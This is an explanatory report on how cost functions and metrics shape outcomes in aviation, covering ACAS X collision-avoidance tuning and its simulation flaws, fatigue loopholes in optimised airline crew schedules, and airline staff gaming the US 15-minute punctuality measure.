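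A low penalty for reversing advice can make the system switch repeatedly between telling a pilot to climb and to descend. Suppose an aircraft is climbing on the system's advice, and the chance of a near collision is 3% if it keeps climbing and 2% if it descends instead. If a near collision has a penalty of 1, reversing lowers the expected collision penalty by 0.01, so the system would reverse if the penalty for doing so were 0.008 but not if it were 0.02. A second later, slightly different measurements may favour climbing again by the same margin. Each reversal minimises the expected penalty when issued, but no pilot could follow the whole sequence.

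Holland and colleagues raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. TCAS similarly allows only one reversal in response to how an encounter develops. The disadvantage of the infinite penalty is that the system can't reverse again, even in a rare encounter where that would help.

The first version also issued 54% more altitude crossings than TCAS. Many of these turned into reversals when the logic calculated that crossing was no longer the best choice. The team changed the penalties so that the logic favoured crossings only in suitable encounters, mainly those in which the aircraft were closing fast vertically. Asmar and Kochenderfer's penalty for crossing when the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart vertically looks like part of this change, although neither paper makes the connection.

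The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but gave more orders to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight much more than a reminder not to climb. The team raised the general penalty for alerts and added another that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the climbs and descents with level-offs and preventive advisories.

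| Problem in the early versions | Change to the costs | Final version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal | 65% or 68% fewer reversals |
| Repeated reversals in one encounter | Infinite cost after the first reversal | 98% fewer complex alert sequences |
| 54% more altitude crossings | Costs that favour crossings only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer crossings |
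| More disruptive climbs and descents | Higher alert cost and a charge for changing vertical speed | 28% fewer disruptive alerts |

These were reward faults, and they occurred only in simulation. The team noticed them because it counted reversals, crossings and types of alert separately instead of relying on the total cost.

The final version of ACAS X was also safer than TCAS. The standard measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Near collisions that the system itself caused fell by half.

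In one example, an aircraft was descending to level off 500 feet from another, which was climbing to its own level. TCAS instructed the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then climb, then level off. ACAS X issued its alert slightly later and instructed the pilot only to level off, which the pilot already intended to do.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the size of some improvements is uncertain, although the direction of each result is the same throughout. The fall in overall alerts is 50% in the text but 59% in the abstract and summary table. The fall in reversals is 68% in the text and 65% in the table. For aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet apart, the reduction is 55% for all alerts and 76% for disruptive ones in the text, but 71% for all alerts and 55% for corrective ones in the table. The two components of the TCAS risk ratio add up to 3.52%, not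 the stated 3.60%.

### No measure may fall below TCAS

During tuning, ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. Because this was a hard constraint, the team could reject a version without agreeing on how many reversals were as bad as one near collision. It also gave them a baseline that pilots already knew.

How well this testing guards against unnecessary alerts depends on what is measured and in how much detail. A lower national alert rate could hide an increase at one airport, so Holland and colleagues also compared alerts by place. ACAS X reduced alerts by 60% around New York, without creating new clusters there, and by 43% to 67% in 13 other areas. However, the recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably contained few encounters in which TCAS had issued no alert. This makes them poor for finding alerts that ACAS X adds, though good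 for finding those it avoids. The team's separate models of common flight procedures could fill only part of this gap.

The final version broke the rule on one measure, because its rate of strengthened alerts was 6% higher than TCAS's. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft continue to converge. TCAS often starts with a disruptive advisory and weakens it later. In the simulations, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

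This is a reasonable defence, because pilots received fewer disruptive alerts overall. But ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. If both rates cover the same encounters, the share of alerts that later became stronger was at least twice as high as with TCAS. A pilot who gets an ACAS X alert would therefore be more likely to need to respond to a second, more urgent one. The team accepted this after looking at the reason for it, so in practice they used the rule to find cases that needed their judgement.

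Later versions changed the balance again. Rosenkrans reports that by June 2014 the project had reached its twelfth run, the first that developers tuned with position data broadcast by other aircraft. The probability of a near collision was about 40% to 60% of that with TCAS, and the alert rate was 30% to 40% lower. The reduction in alerts was smaller than in 2013, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different surveillance data and perhaps different encounters.

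### Letting a computer choose the costs

Adjusting the costs by hand is difficult because they interact. Smith counted 46 design parameters in ACAS X and noted that people find it hard to predict what changing them will do. Smith automated part of the work for ACAS Xo, a variant for special procedures such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. A program varied five of the parameters, tested each combination on 100,000 simulated pairs of approaches, and looked for the lowest value of

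0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × unnecessary alert rate.

The program used a second reward function to choose the penalties in the first. This second function treats a rise of one percentage point in the risk ratio as being as bad as a rise of 19 points in the rate of unnecessary alerts. Smith tried several weightings and checked the chosen one against a manual ranking of the results. The second function left out reversals and strengthenings, so they could serve as held-out measures.

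Two of the five parameters define how close aircraft must come to count as a near collision. When computing the logic, the program could set the horizontal threshold anywhere from 200 to 400 feet and the vertical threshold anywhere up to 100 feet, but Smith still judged the results by the usual 500 and 100 feet. The definition that makes the system behave best may therefore differ from the one used to judge it. The tuned logic outperformed TCAS on both safety and unnecessary alerts, including in encounter sets that Smith had kept out of the tuning.

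### Tuning to a flawed simulation

Testing a collision avoidance system on new simulated encounters does not reveal an error that the simulator makes in every encounter. *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* (Stroeve, 2025), an IEEE conference paper from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), examined one such error.

Altimeters measure height from air pressure and are never exact. Safety studies have usually simulated each encounter once with perfect readings, recorded the vertical distance at which the aircraft pass, and then added a random error to that distance. This method mistakenly assumes that altimeter errors don't affect what the system tells the pilots.

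One of Stroeve's encounters shows why that assumption can fail. Two descending aircraft had ACAS Xa, the airliner version, but only one pilot followed the advisories. With perfect sensors, the system first advised that pilot to keep descending, then reversed to a climb after five seconds, and the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart. With small sensor errors, the system sometimes advised the pilot to descend faster instead, and a near collision followed. Adding a typical altimeter error to the 1,376 feet would not have revealed that near collision.

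Stroeve then compared the shortcut with simulations that included the altimeter errors from the start, using four sets of 50,000 encounters, all between aircraft on course for a near collision. The table shows how much including the errors directly raised the estimated probability of a near collision.

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
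| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both turns and changes in vertical speed | 5.8% | 10% |

The shortcut underestimated the risk for both systems, but more for ACAS Xa. Stroeve suggests this may be because developers tuned ACAS Xa's reward function and related algorithms in simulations that used the shortcut, which made the logic less robust to real altimeter errors. Engineers tuned TCAS's rules too, but Stroeve argues that experts can interpret those rules, which helps prevent excessive tuning.

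The 63% may also reflect ACAS Xa's much lower starting risk than TCAS in encounters with turns, since the same added risk is a larger percentage of a smaller starting figure. Suppose, hypothetically, that the errors raised the number of near collisions from 100 to 105.6 for TCAS and from 10 to 16.3 for ACAS Xa. The increases would be 5.6% and 63%, although the errors added about six near collisions in each case. Stroeve found that sensor errors contributed very little to the total risk in encounters with turns only.

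A low starting point can't explain everything, however, because in encounters with changes in vertical speed, sensor errors added more risk in absolute terms for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. This fits the tuning explanation better, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the two systems. Stroeve's study did not test the explanation directly by tuning the costs again with altimeter errors in the simulation and checking whether the difference shrank.

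With perfect sensors and standard pilot responses, ACAS Xa prevented considerably more of the near collisions in the difficult encounters than TCAS did, so these results don't mean it is less safe overall. The encounter sets also don't reflect how often each situation occurs in real traffic, so the percentages are not estimates of risk in service.

Pilots' responses had a much larger effect than the choice between the two systems. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded in the standard way, and 450 feet apart when one did nothing. When both responded but one was slow, the system reversed that pilot's instruction just as the pilot began to follow the original one, and the aircraft nearly collided.

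Stroeve recommends that the simulations used to approve a system differ from those used to design it. Developers commonly test with other encounter models, but new flight paths will not reveal flaws in how a simulation models altimeters or pilots if those parts stay the same. According to Stroeve, official validation studies of ACAS Xa in 2018 and 2022 still used a simplified treatment of altimeters. Holland and colleagues had planned stress tests and trials with other models of pilot response, which could expose different weaknesses.

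### Drones that cannot pass each other

Stroeve also simulated ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft. Besides last-minute advisories, it gives the remote pilot earlier guidance on which headings would keep the aircraft well clear of others. The simulated remote pilot followed this guidance exactly and turned back towards the planned route as soon as the guidance allowed.

In one case, two drones flew at 110 knots on paths that crossed at a right angle, and only one of them gave way. When that drone took 12 seconds to respond to each change in the guidance, it swung left and right three times before it passed in front of the other, which added 5.1 kilometres to its flight. When it took one second, it made smaller swings and flew an extra 3.7 kilometres.

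When the paths met at 45 degrees, the drone never got past the other drone. It kept turning away, turning back towards its route and meeting the other drone again. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which two processes keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. When both drones followed the guidance, they pushed each other further and further from their destinations.

The pattern was sensitive to small changes. A faster drone eventually passed in front, after an extra 10.6 kilometres. With random sensor errors and delays, a drone sometimes escaped by turning behind the other, although it came closer than the well-clear limit. A human pilot might also notice the pattern and choose another route, but an automatic system that always followed the guidance would not.

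Stroeve doesn't establish that the reward function undervalued reaching the destination. The simulated pilot's habit of returning to the planned route contributed to the livelock. Developers also optimised the horizontal and vertical advisories of ACAS Xu separately, because the combined problem was too large, and derived the well-clear guidance from the resulting tables by a method that does not guarantee the best solution. The reward formula isn't public, so outsiders can't work out whether optimising it with unlimited computing power would still produce the livelock.

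### What the published standards leave out

The standard for TCAS defines its logic over 744 pages, including the values of its parameters. The standard for ACAS Xa defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, but it omits the reward function and the probability model that produced the lookup tables. RTCA, the US standards body, distributes the finished tables, which take up 80 megabytes. The standard for ACAS Xu also omits the reward function and probability model, and its tables take up 5 gigabytes.

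A manufacturer can build a working device from these materials, and researchers with access to the tables can simulate its behaviour, as Stroeve did. But neither can trace an odd advisory to a particular cost, or change that cost and compute new tables to see whether the problem goes away. The costs that Asmar and Kochenderfer published come from an earlier stage of the project and are ten years older than the current standard, which dates from June 2023 according to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance* (2023).

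### ACAS X in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airliners carry either system. It covers turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, considers ACAS Xa the only variant proven equivalent to TCAS in European airspace.

Political pressure in the United States to adopt ACAS X comes from the collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over the Potomac River in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on board. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill with provisions on ACAS Xa and on ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, as AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* describes. The Senate had passed a different bill, which would require cockpit equipment that receives the positions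 other aircraft broadcast.

On 17 November 2026, US lawmakers agreed in principle to require air traffic data equipment, but Congress had yet to pass a final law, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026) reports that the US National Academies called the next day for faster standards and certification for helicopter collision avoidance systems.

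ACAS Xa would not have ordered the airliner to manoeuvre. The TCAS on board worked properly, but it does not issue instructions so close to the ground, and ACAS Xa has the same altitude limit. In FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, says either system would have given only a traffic alert. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter warned its crew of the traffic 73 seconds before the collision.

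Investigators mainly blamed the placement and oversight of the helicopter route, not the equipment. But the accident also shows a drawback of the altitude limit, which prevents the system from issuing instructions at such a low height. Suchy told investigators that lowering the limit would be the only way to get an instruction there.

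## Crew schedules that obey the rest rules and still exhaust crews

The designers of ACAS X gave a numerical weight to almost everything they cared about. Airline crew-scheduling software usually minimises cost, but protection against exhaustion comes from legal flight time limitations, which cap flying time and duty time and set minimum rest periods. The software treats these limits as hard constraints, so it looks for the cheapest legal schedule, however tiring, unless someone adds fatigue to the formula.

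### From a timetable to a roster

Crew planning starts after an airline has fixed its timetable and assigned its aircraft. Planners first build pairings, which are sequences of flights, connections and rest periods that begin and end at a crew's home base (Benammour, Rochefort and colleagues, *Improving regularity in the crew pairing*, 2025). They then assign the pairings to individual crew members to produce each person's roster, typically for a month.

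*Variational Quantum Optimization Benchmark Suite for Airline Crew Pairing and More* (2025) describes the simplest way to make pairings. A program links one day's flights into duties, with each flight leaving from the airport where the previous one landed. It then joins duties from different days into pairings that return to base and discards any combination that breaks a rule.

Next, the program chooses the set of pairings that covers the timetable at the lowest cost. Let c_p be the cost of pairing p, let y_p be 1 if the plan uses that pairing and 0 if it doesn't, and let a_fp be 1 if the pairing includes flight f. The program minimises

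Σ c_p y_p, subject to Σ a_fp y_p = 1 for every flight f,

where both sums run over all legal pairings. The condition means that exactly one pairing covers each flight. Other conditions can limit the number of crews at each base.

A month's timetable may contain 50,000 flights, which can be combined into far too many legal pairings to list. Most programs therefore use column generation, which starts with a small selection of pairings and adds useful ones. At each stage, the program calculates a price for every flight, roughly what the plan would save if it didn't have to cover that flight. Suppose three flights have prices of €900, €700 and €600, or €2,200 in total. The program would add a new pairing that covers all three for €2,000, because it looks €200 cheaper than the current arrangement, but not one that costs €2,300.

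*HeuriGym* (2025), a test of scheduling programs written by language models, gives the main costs as wages, hotels and deadhead travel, in which crew members fly as passengers to reach their next job. Only pairings that meet the legal limits may enter the list. The program then compares them only by their costs and the flights they cover, neither of which shows how well the crew would sleep.

Rostering often uses a different reward formula. *Fatigue Risk Management System*, a 2024 guide from the crew-scheduling software maker Jeppesen, explains that crews in North America commonly choose their work in order of seniority. Elsewhere, an optimiser usually distributes the pairings and is rewarded for each crew request it grants. In *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025), the main objective is pilots' satisfaction, measured by how many of their weighted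 preferences the roster meets. Meeting these preferences doesn't guarantee rest either, because a pilot may request a tiring combination of pairings to get a particular day off.

### Why plans end up at the legal limits

Rest away from base costs an airline money, so if the law requires ten hours, the cheapest legal plan will tend to give crews as close to ten as departure times allow. If longer duties mean fewer crews, the optimiser will also lengthen duties up to the legal limit.

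Airlines can also adjust the timetable. Jeppesen's guide describes flights that planners re-time to fall just below a limit, so that two pilots can legally do work that would otherwise need three. In its example, two pilots report at 17:00 and arrive 11 hours later, at night, at a difficult airport. They probably can't sleep during the afternoon beforehand, so changing the roster around the flight won't make it a good one.

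In *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues as key aviation safety concerns*, the European Transport Workers' Federation lists the repeated use of maximum duty periods among its concerns. Airlines do leave some margin below the limits, mainly so that a delay doesn't make a duty illegal.

### A ten-hour rest in daylight

In this invented example, a crew finishes an overnight duty at a distant airport at 06:00 every day, and a crew must report there at 16:00 for a flight home. The law requires ten hours of rest. The airline can send home the crew that arrived that morning or the crew that arrived the morning before. Giving crews the extra day means keeping one more crew at the airport, which costs an additional €1,200 a day in hotels, allowances and pay.

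| | Return the same day | Return the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Rest period | 06:00 to 16:00 (10 hours) | 06:00 to 16:00 the next day (34 hours) |
| Legal | Yes | Yes |
| Extra cost per day | €0 | €1,200 |
| Last main sleep | 4 hours, in daytime | 8 hours, at night |
| Predicted alertness at the last landing | 1,400 | 3,000 |

Both plans cover every flight, so the program chooses the same-day return. The crew go to bed at 07:30 but wake at 11:30 because the body clock makes it hard to sleep through the middle of the day. They land at home at 22:00 on only four hours of sleep.

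The ten-hour rest minimum is a proxy for sleep. Resting from 22:00 to 08:00 would allow a full night in bed, but the rule counts ten hours of daylight as the same amount of rest. The tiring plan results from a fault in the reward rather than a software bug.

Regulators have long known that schedules can obey the rest rules and still exhaust crews. Flight Safety Foundation (2011) quotes Tom Nesthus, a psychologist at the FAA's Civil Aerospace Medical Institute, as saying that every airline had some operations that fatigue criteria could class as unsafe, "but they are flown legally".

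### Three timetables, three sets of rules and a fatigue model

Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues (2010), in *The Best Rest*, measured how much protection the legal limits gave when they were an optimiser's only constraints. They used scheduling software to build crew schedules from the published timetables of China Southern Airlines, Lufthansa and Northwest Airlines under each of three national or regional rule sets. All the flights used Airbus A320s with two pilots. The flights averaged 2.5 hours on Northwest's timetable and less than two hours on the others.

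| Rules | Limits on work | Minimum rest between duties | Longer rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duty time, with lower limits for many flights or unfavourable hours | 10 hours | 36 hours, after no more than seven days of work |
| United States | Flying time, with no real limit on duty time | 8 hours | 24 hours in any seven days |
| China | Flying time and duty time | 10 hours | 48 hours in any seven days |

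For comparison, the researchers built schedules with no limits on flying, duty or rest, requiring only that the alertness predicted by the Boeing Alertness Model stay above a minimum on every flight. A fatigue model of this kind estimates alertness from a person's recent sleep, time awake and the time of day. If it has only a roster, it must also estimate when the person sleeps. The study reported alertness on a scale from 0 to 10,000.

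Hellerström and colleagues looked at the lowest alertness in each schedule and at the average alertness for the 1%, 5% and 10% of flights where it was lowest, because an average over all flights would have hidden the worst ones. They measured efficiency mainly by how far a schedule fell short of a theoretically perfect one.

None of the three rule sets fully protected crews against low alertness. The American rules gave the most efficient schedules and the least protection. The European rules protected crews slightly better than the Chinese ones but gave the least efficient schedules. Schedules under all three included rest during the day, when pilots would find it hard to sleep, and maximum-length duties that ended close to midnight. On some flights, crews had low alertness under any schedule because the flights left very early or arrived very late.

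The schedules built with the alertness model beat all the others on both alertness and the main measure of efficiency. On a second measure, flying time per working day, schedules built under the American rules did better on the Chinese timetable. The efficiency gain is good evidence that the legal limits ruled out many efficient plans that were acceptable under the model. The alertness gain is weaker evidence, because the same model was used to build and score the schedules. An optimiser tends to select plans whose alertness the model overestimates, so real crews might benefit less than the scores suggest.

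### Rewarding the most tiring legal schedule

An ordinary schedule reveals only the loopholes that save money on one timetable, and others may become profitable when departure times change. To find these other loopholes in advance, Hellerström and colleagues rewarded the optimiser for producing the most tiring schedules the rules allowed.

In effect, this reverses the sign of a fatigue penalty. If F is the total fatigue in a plan and w is a weight, a protective scheduler minimises cost + wF, while the stress test minimises cost − wF. The hard constraints stay the same, so every resulting pattern is legal. In the invented example, the test would choose the ten-hour daytime rest even if it saved no money.

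This is a search for the worst case. It shows rule-makers which combinations of duty and rest they have failed to exclude, but it doesn't estimate how often crews would work them. It also depends on the fatigue model, so it can't find a pattern that exhausts real people but that the model rates as harmless.

### Repairing the Chinese rules

Hellerström and colleagues used these schedules to improve the Chinese rules, working with the Chinese timetable. To find missing protections, they sorted the flights by predicted alertness and examined the duties and rest periods before those with the lowest. They drafted rules to prevent the patterns they found and reran the optimiser with each rule alone and with combinations of rules.

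To find rules that were too strict, Hellerström and colleagues counted the legal limits broken by the schedule built only on the alertness model. It broke the minimum rest after a duty 475 times, the maximum flying time in a duty 393 times and the maximum duty time 172 times. Many of these limits were therefore reducing efficiency where the model predicted little danger.

Over three rounds, they tried nine changes and kept five:

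- Pilots could not report for duty more than once in a 24-hour day.
- Duties that fell partly between 23:00 and 03:30 had a lower maximum length.
- The limit on flying time in a duty became less strict.
- The minimum rest after a duty became shorter.
- A new limit on duty length applied after short rests that had previously been illegal.

Average flying time per day rose from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours 21 minutes, and predicted alertness improved by 250 to 700 points. In a final stress test, alertness in the worst legal schedules was 250 to 450 points higher than before.

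A shorter minimum rest could be part of a safer set of rules, because a nine-hour rest at night can allow more sleep than a ten-hour rest by day, and a ten-hour minimum permits only the daytime rest. The new limit on the duty that follows reduces the risk from the shorter rest.

Hellerström and colleagues used the same timetable to work out the repair and to measure its effect. With another airline's flights, the repair might help less or new loopholes might appear. The final stress test reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because it used the same flights.

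### A new rule, an alertness limit or a fatigue penalty

An airline that finds a tiring pattern can forbid it with a new rule, forbid any flight on which the crew's predicted alertness falls below some level, or add fatigue to the cost function.

Suppose the airline in the invented example adds a rule that any rest starting between 04:00 and 10:00 must last at least 12 hours. Planners could comply by moving the flight home two hours later. The crew would still wake at 11:30 after four hours of sleep, but they would land at midnight instead of 22:00, more tired than before the rule was added.

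Jeppesen's guide warns that a good optimiser may find "creative ways of dealing with the new rules", which can raise the risk in cases that the rules don't cover. Shortening night duties, for example, could increase the risk, because covering the same flights would take more night duties, often on consecutive nights, and each would add a journey to and from work. The guide recommends stress-testing the whole set of rules after adding any new one.

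A minimum-alertness limit targets fatigue more directly and is easy to explain and audit. Jeppesen mentions 1,250 points at the start of the descent as a possible limit. The same-day return scores 1,400, so it would still be allowed. A limit of 1,500 would forbid it, but might also forbid early and late flights that no schedule can bring up to that level. Such a limit also gives the optimiser no reward for raising a flight from 1,600 to 3,000, however little that costs. Jeppesen therefore considers these limits ineffective for reducing an airline's overall fatigue risk.

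If the cost function penalises low alertness, every improvement lowers the total. Suppose it adds €1 for each point by which alertness falls below 3,500. The same-day return then has a penalty of €2,100. The next-day return has a penalty of €500 and an extra cost of €1,200, which total €1,700, so the program chooses it. At €0.50 a point, the totals would be €1,050 and €1,450, and the crew would again get the daytime rest. The choice changes at €0.75 a point, which is the extra €1,200 divided by the 1,600-point difference in alertness.

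*FTL Effectiveness* (Klemets, 2023) gives an idea of how much such a penalty might achieve. Klemets, who works at Jeppesen and co-wrote the 2010 study, built plans for European short-haul fleets under the EU limits then known as Subpart Q. Some plans had a small penalty for fatigue, and others had a small reward for it. The first three columns of numbers show a measure of average fatigue risk, where lower is better.

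| Fleet | Legal limits only | With penalty | With reward | Efficiency lost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France A320 | 20 | 11 | 25 | 0.25% |
| Lufthansa A320 | 26 | 17 | 33 | 1.2% |
| KLM 737 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 0.13% |
| SunExpress 737 | 242 | 223 | 249 | 1.2% |

Under identical rules, the risk for the KLM fleet varied more than threefold depending on whether the optimiser had a small incentive to avoid fatigue or to cause it. The plans are simulations and don't describe how these airlines roster their crews. SunExpress had by far the highest risk and the smallest percentage improvement, possibly because much of its fatigue came from the hours of the flights themselves.

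A large enough saving can outweigh a fatigue penalty, so an airline may also want an alertness limit to exclude the worst flights. A pairing can also look harmless alone but become tiring when it follows another on a roster, so Jeppesen recommends applying the penalty again during rostering. It also advises airlines to give crews' own requests more weight than the model's predictions, because the model predicts how an average person would respond.

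The penalty also has support from outside Jeppesen. *Research on optimization of flight crew scheduling considering pilot fatigue* used data from an airline and concluded that a soft constraint was a more reasonable way to balance cost and fatigue.

### How much weight the 2010 study can bear

Three of the four people who wrote *The Best Rest* worked for Jeppesen and the fourth worked for Boeing, which owned Jeppesen at the time. Jeppesen sells scheduling software and fatigue-management tools that use the Boeing model, so it had a commercial interest in showing that legal limits were inadequate. Anyone can check that a ten-hour daytime rest is legal, so this interest matters less for the loopholes than for the claim that scheduling with the model would be both safer and more productive.

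That claim depends on a model that researchers had not fully validated in airline operations. Hellerström and colleagues acknowledged this and advised against using any model for scheduling without validation and other checks. Jeppesen (2011) later announced a larger study, which compared seven sets of rules on 300 airline fleets. It reached similar conclusions but came from the same company.

The FAA has also since introduced new limits, Part 117. Foltz and Healy explain in *Impact of the WOCL on Short-Call Reserve Flightcrews* that the new rules take account of the time of day, which the old ones did not. The American result from 2010 is therefore weak evidence about current US airline schedules.

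New EU flight time limits for airlines replaced the Subpart Q rules in 2016. *Assessing FTL Effectiveness* (Klemets and Magnus, 2025) used a fatigue model to compare optimised rosters under the old and new rules. On long-haul flights, predicted fatigue risk fell by 7.8% under the new rules, and crew efficiency fell by 7.0%. On short-haul flights, predicted risk rose by 3.2%, and efficiency still fell by 0.6%.

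Subpart Q still applies to some smaller operations. EASA's *Fatigue Risk Management* says that in February 2026 the agency proposed new limits for air taxis, emergency medical aeroplanes and single-pilot commercial flights.

### What European crews reported

Two studies for EASA asked crews how sleepy they were on real duties rather than relying on a model's predictions. The first had 392 participants, including 265 pilots, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. ASDNews' *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitation for Aircrew Members* (2025) reports that the second followed more than 220 pilots and cabin crew at eight airlines.

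*Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)* (Sallinen, Åkerstedt and colleagues, 2025) combined the results. Crew members rated their sleepiness from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake") as the last flight of a duty began its descent. The table shows how often they gave a rating of 7 or more. In an earlier driving experiment, almost half the participants had a significantly higher risk of an accident or erratic driving within minutes of a rating of 7.

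| Type of duty | Ratings of 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Daytime | 16% |
| Late finish | 31% |
| Night | 32% |
| Night, longer than 10 hours | 42% |
| Longer than 13 hours, starting between 06:00 and 13:29 | 40% |

These figures confirm that crews can follow the EU limits and still be very tired. They don't show how much of that fatigue a different cost function would have prevented, because somebody has to fly the night flights in the timetable. When EASA published the first study, it acknowledged that limits alone were not enough to prevent high fatigue at night. It later added stricter requirements for managing fatigue on night duties and late finishes.

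In the companion report *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL2.0)*, Roelen, Marsman and van Drongelen (2025) judged the basic principles of the EU limits to be sound. Longer duties and more flights increased fatigue, as the limits assume. But sleep in the previous 24 hours was a strong and consistent predictor of fatigue, and a rest rule can only provide time for sleep. For instance, a rule against being awake for more than 18 hours during standby duties may not work for someone who slept badly beforehand. Roelen and colleagues concluded that further restricting duty length and the number of flights could be ineffective because so many factors interact.

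Controlled rest is a short break in which one pilot may sleep in the cockpit. EASA intends it for unexpected fatigue, but in almost 30% of the cases studied, pilots used it because they had expected to be tired. Pilots were therefore using an emergency measure routinely to get through some duties that complied with the rest rules.

*Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL 2.0)* (Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared the second study's ratings with the Boeing model's predictions. The two mostly agreed, though the model appeared to underestimate how often high fatigue occurred on days with three to seven flights. An optimiser that used the model might therefore schedule too many such days. Aeschbach and colleagues stress that their comparison was not a validation. They gave the model records of when people had actually slept, whereas airlines usually have it estimate sleep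 from the roster, which tends to make its predictions less accurate.

*Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, a study of short- and medium-haul flying in Brazil, likewise warns that fatigue models can miss real fatigue and should not be the only basis for approving a demanding roster. It suggests that optimisers also keep duty time to 44 hours or less, and flights to fewer than 16, in any seven days. These limits don't depend on a model's estimate of sleep, but an optimiser could again plan right up to them.

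### Recent scheduling research

Much recent research still treats crew pairing as a problem of minimising cost within legal limits. *HeuriGym* does so, as does *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization* (2026), in which language models write and improve the scheduling program. In both, fatigue affects the plan only through the limits. Better search could lower costs, but it could also find more of the tiring patterns that the limits allow. Commercial systems can include more than cost in their formulas, and Jeppesen's guide lists robustness and crews' quality of life among the usual terms.

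Benammour and colleagues rewarded regularity, or using the same pairings on many different days, as well as low cost. When they tested the method on data from a large Asian airline, regularity improved by up to 88% with very little extra cost. They expect regular pairings to give crews more predictable lives and to make disruptions easier to handle. But the formula has no separate term for fatigue, so the method could repeat a tiring pairing all month as readily as a restful one.

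## Punctuality targets and recovery from disruption

Crew schedulers assume that flights will run to the timetable. When a storm or a broken aircraft makes that impossible, the airline has to decide which flights to delay, which to cancel and where to send aircraft and crews. Regulators judge airlines by simple measures, such as the share of flights that arrive on time, and recovery software ranks possible plans by a cost formula. Both the measures and the formula can leave out things that matter to passengers.

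The evidence about official measures comes from economists who studied how airlines and their staff responded to them. It concerns people and firms, not AI, but it covers many years of real operations. Most of the evidence about recovery software comes from simulations.

### The 15-minute measure

The U.S. Department of Transportation counts a flight as on time if it operates less than 15 minutes after its scheduled time. For arrivals, the clock stops at the gate. Large airlines have had to report their punctuality since 1987, and the department publishes a monthly ranking based on the share of late flights:

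late share = (flights that arrive 15 or more minutes late) ÷ (all flights).

A 14-minute delay counts the same as an early arrival, and a 16-minute delay counts the same as a five-hour one.

Suppose two aircraft land together and only one ground crew is free to bring one to its gate. Without help, flight A will be 16 minutes late and flight B 75 minutes late. The crew can save two minutes on A or ten on B. Helping A reduces the number of flights counted as late from two to one. Helping B saves five times as many minutes but leaves both flights counted as late, so a manager who cares only about the ranking will help A.

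The measure also depends on the scheduled arrival time, which the airline chooses. An airline can therefore improve its score by running its flights better or by publishing later arrival times.

### Bonuses tied to the ranking

In February 1995, Continental Airlines began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month in which it ranked in the top five for punctuality among the ten airlines then reporting. TWA started a similar scheme in June 1996. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, tested whether these bonuses led staff to hurry the flights closest to the 15-minute limit for lateness.

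The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) used data on about three million flights from 1995 to 1998 to predict each flight's delay at the moment it touched down. In its example, a flight that lands nine minutes after its scheduled arrival time and normally needs six minutes to reach the gate has a predicted delay of 15 minutes. Nobody can know long in advance which flights will have this predicted delay, so any special effort has to happen on the day.

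At Continental, flights predicted to be just over the limit had the shortest taxi times. Flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes had taxi times 13%, or about 47 seconds, shorter than flights with a predicted delay of less than ten minutes. Their taxi times were also significantly shorter than those of flights at least 25 minutes late, which should have reached their gates fastest if staff wanted to reduce long delays. TWA showed a similar pattern after it introduced its bonus but not before. Airlines without bonuses gave no special treatment to flights near the limit.

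Part of the improvement came from false reporting. Some aircraft sent their arrival times automatically, while staff recorded others by hand. The improvement was larger for aircraft that Forbes and colleagues classified as manually recorded, but it also appeared for the automatic ones, so some flights did reach the gate sooner.

The study found no such effect at American Airlines, US Airways or United, which introduced bonuses between 2003 and 2009, probably because staff had almost no chance of earning them. These schemes paid only for first or, in some cases, second place in a ranking that had grown to between 17 and 20 airlines. Hawaiian Airlines or Aloha Airlines came first in 98% of the months from November 2003 to the end of 2010. American's staff earned no bonuses in the first year of their scheme, whereas Continental's staff earned them in ten months of their first year.

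The airlines' response is clearer than the harm to passengers. In simulations, the saved seconds could raise an airline by at least one place in the ranking, which would mislead anyone who used the ranking to judge delays in general. But the researchers found no evidence that hurrying these flights delayed others, though they could not rule it out.

### Longer schedules for the same flights

Schedule padding means adding time to a flight's published duration so that the flight is more likely to arrive "on time". Airlines have reason to limit padding, because crew pay often depends on the scheduled time and passengers dislike long journeys.

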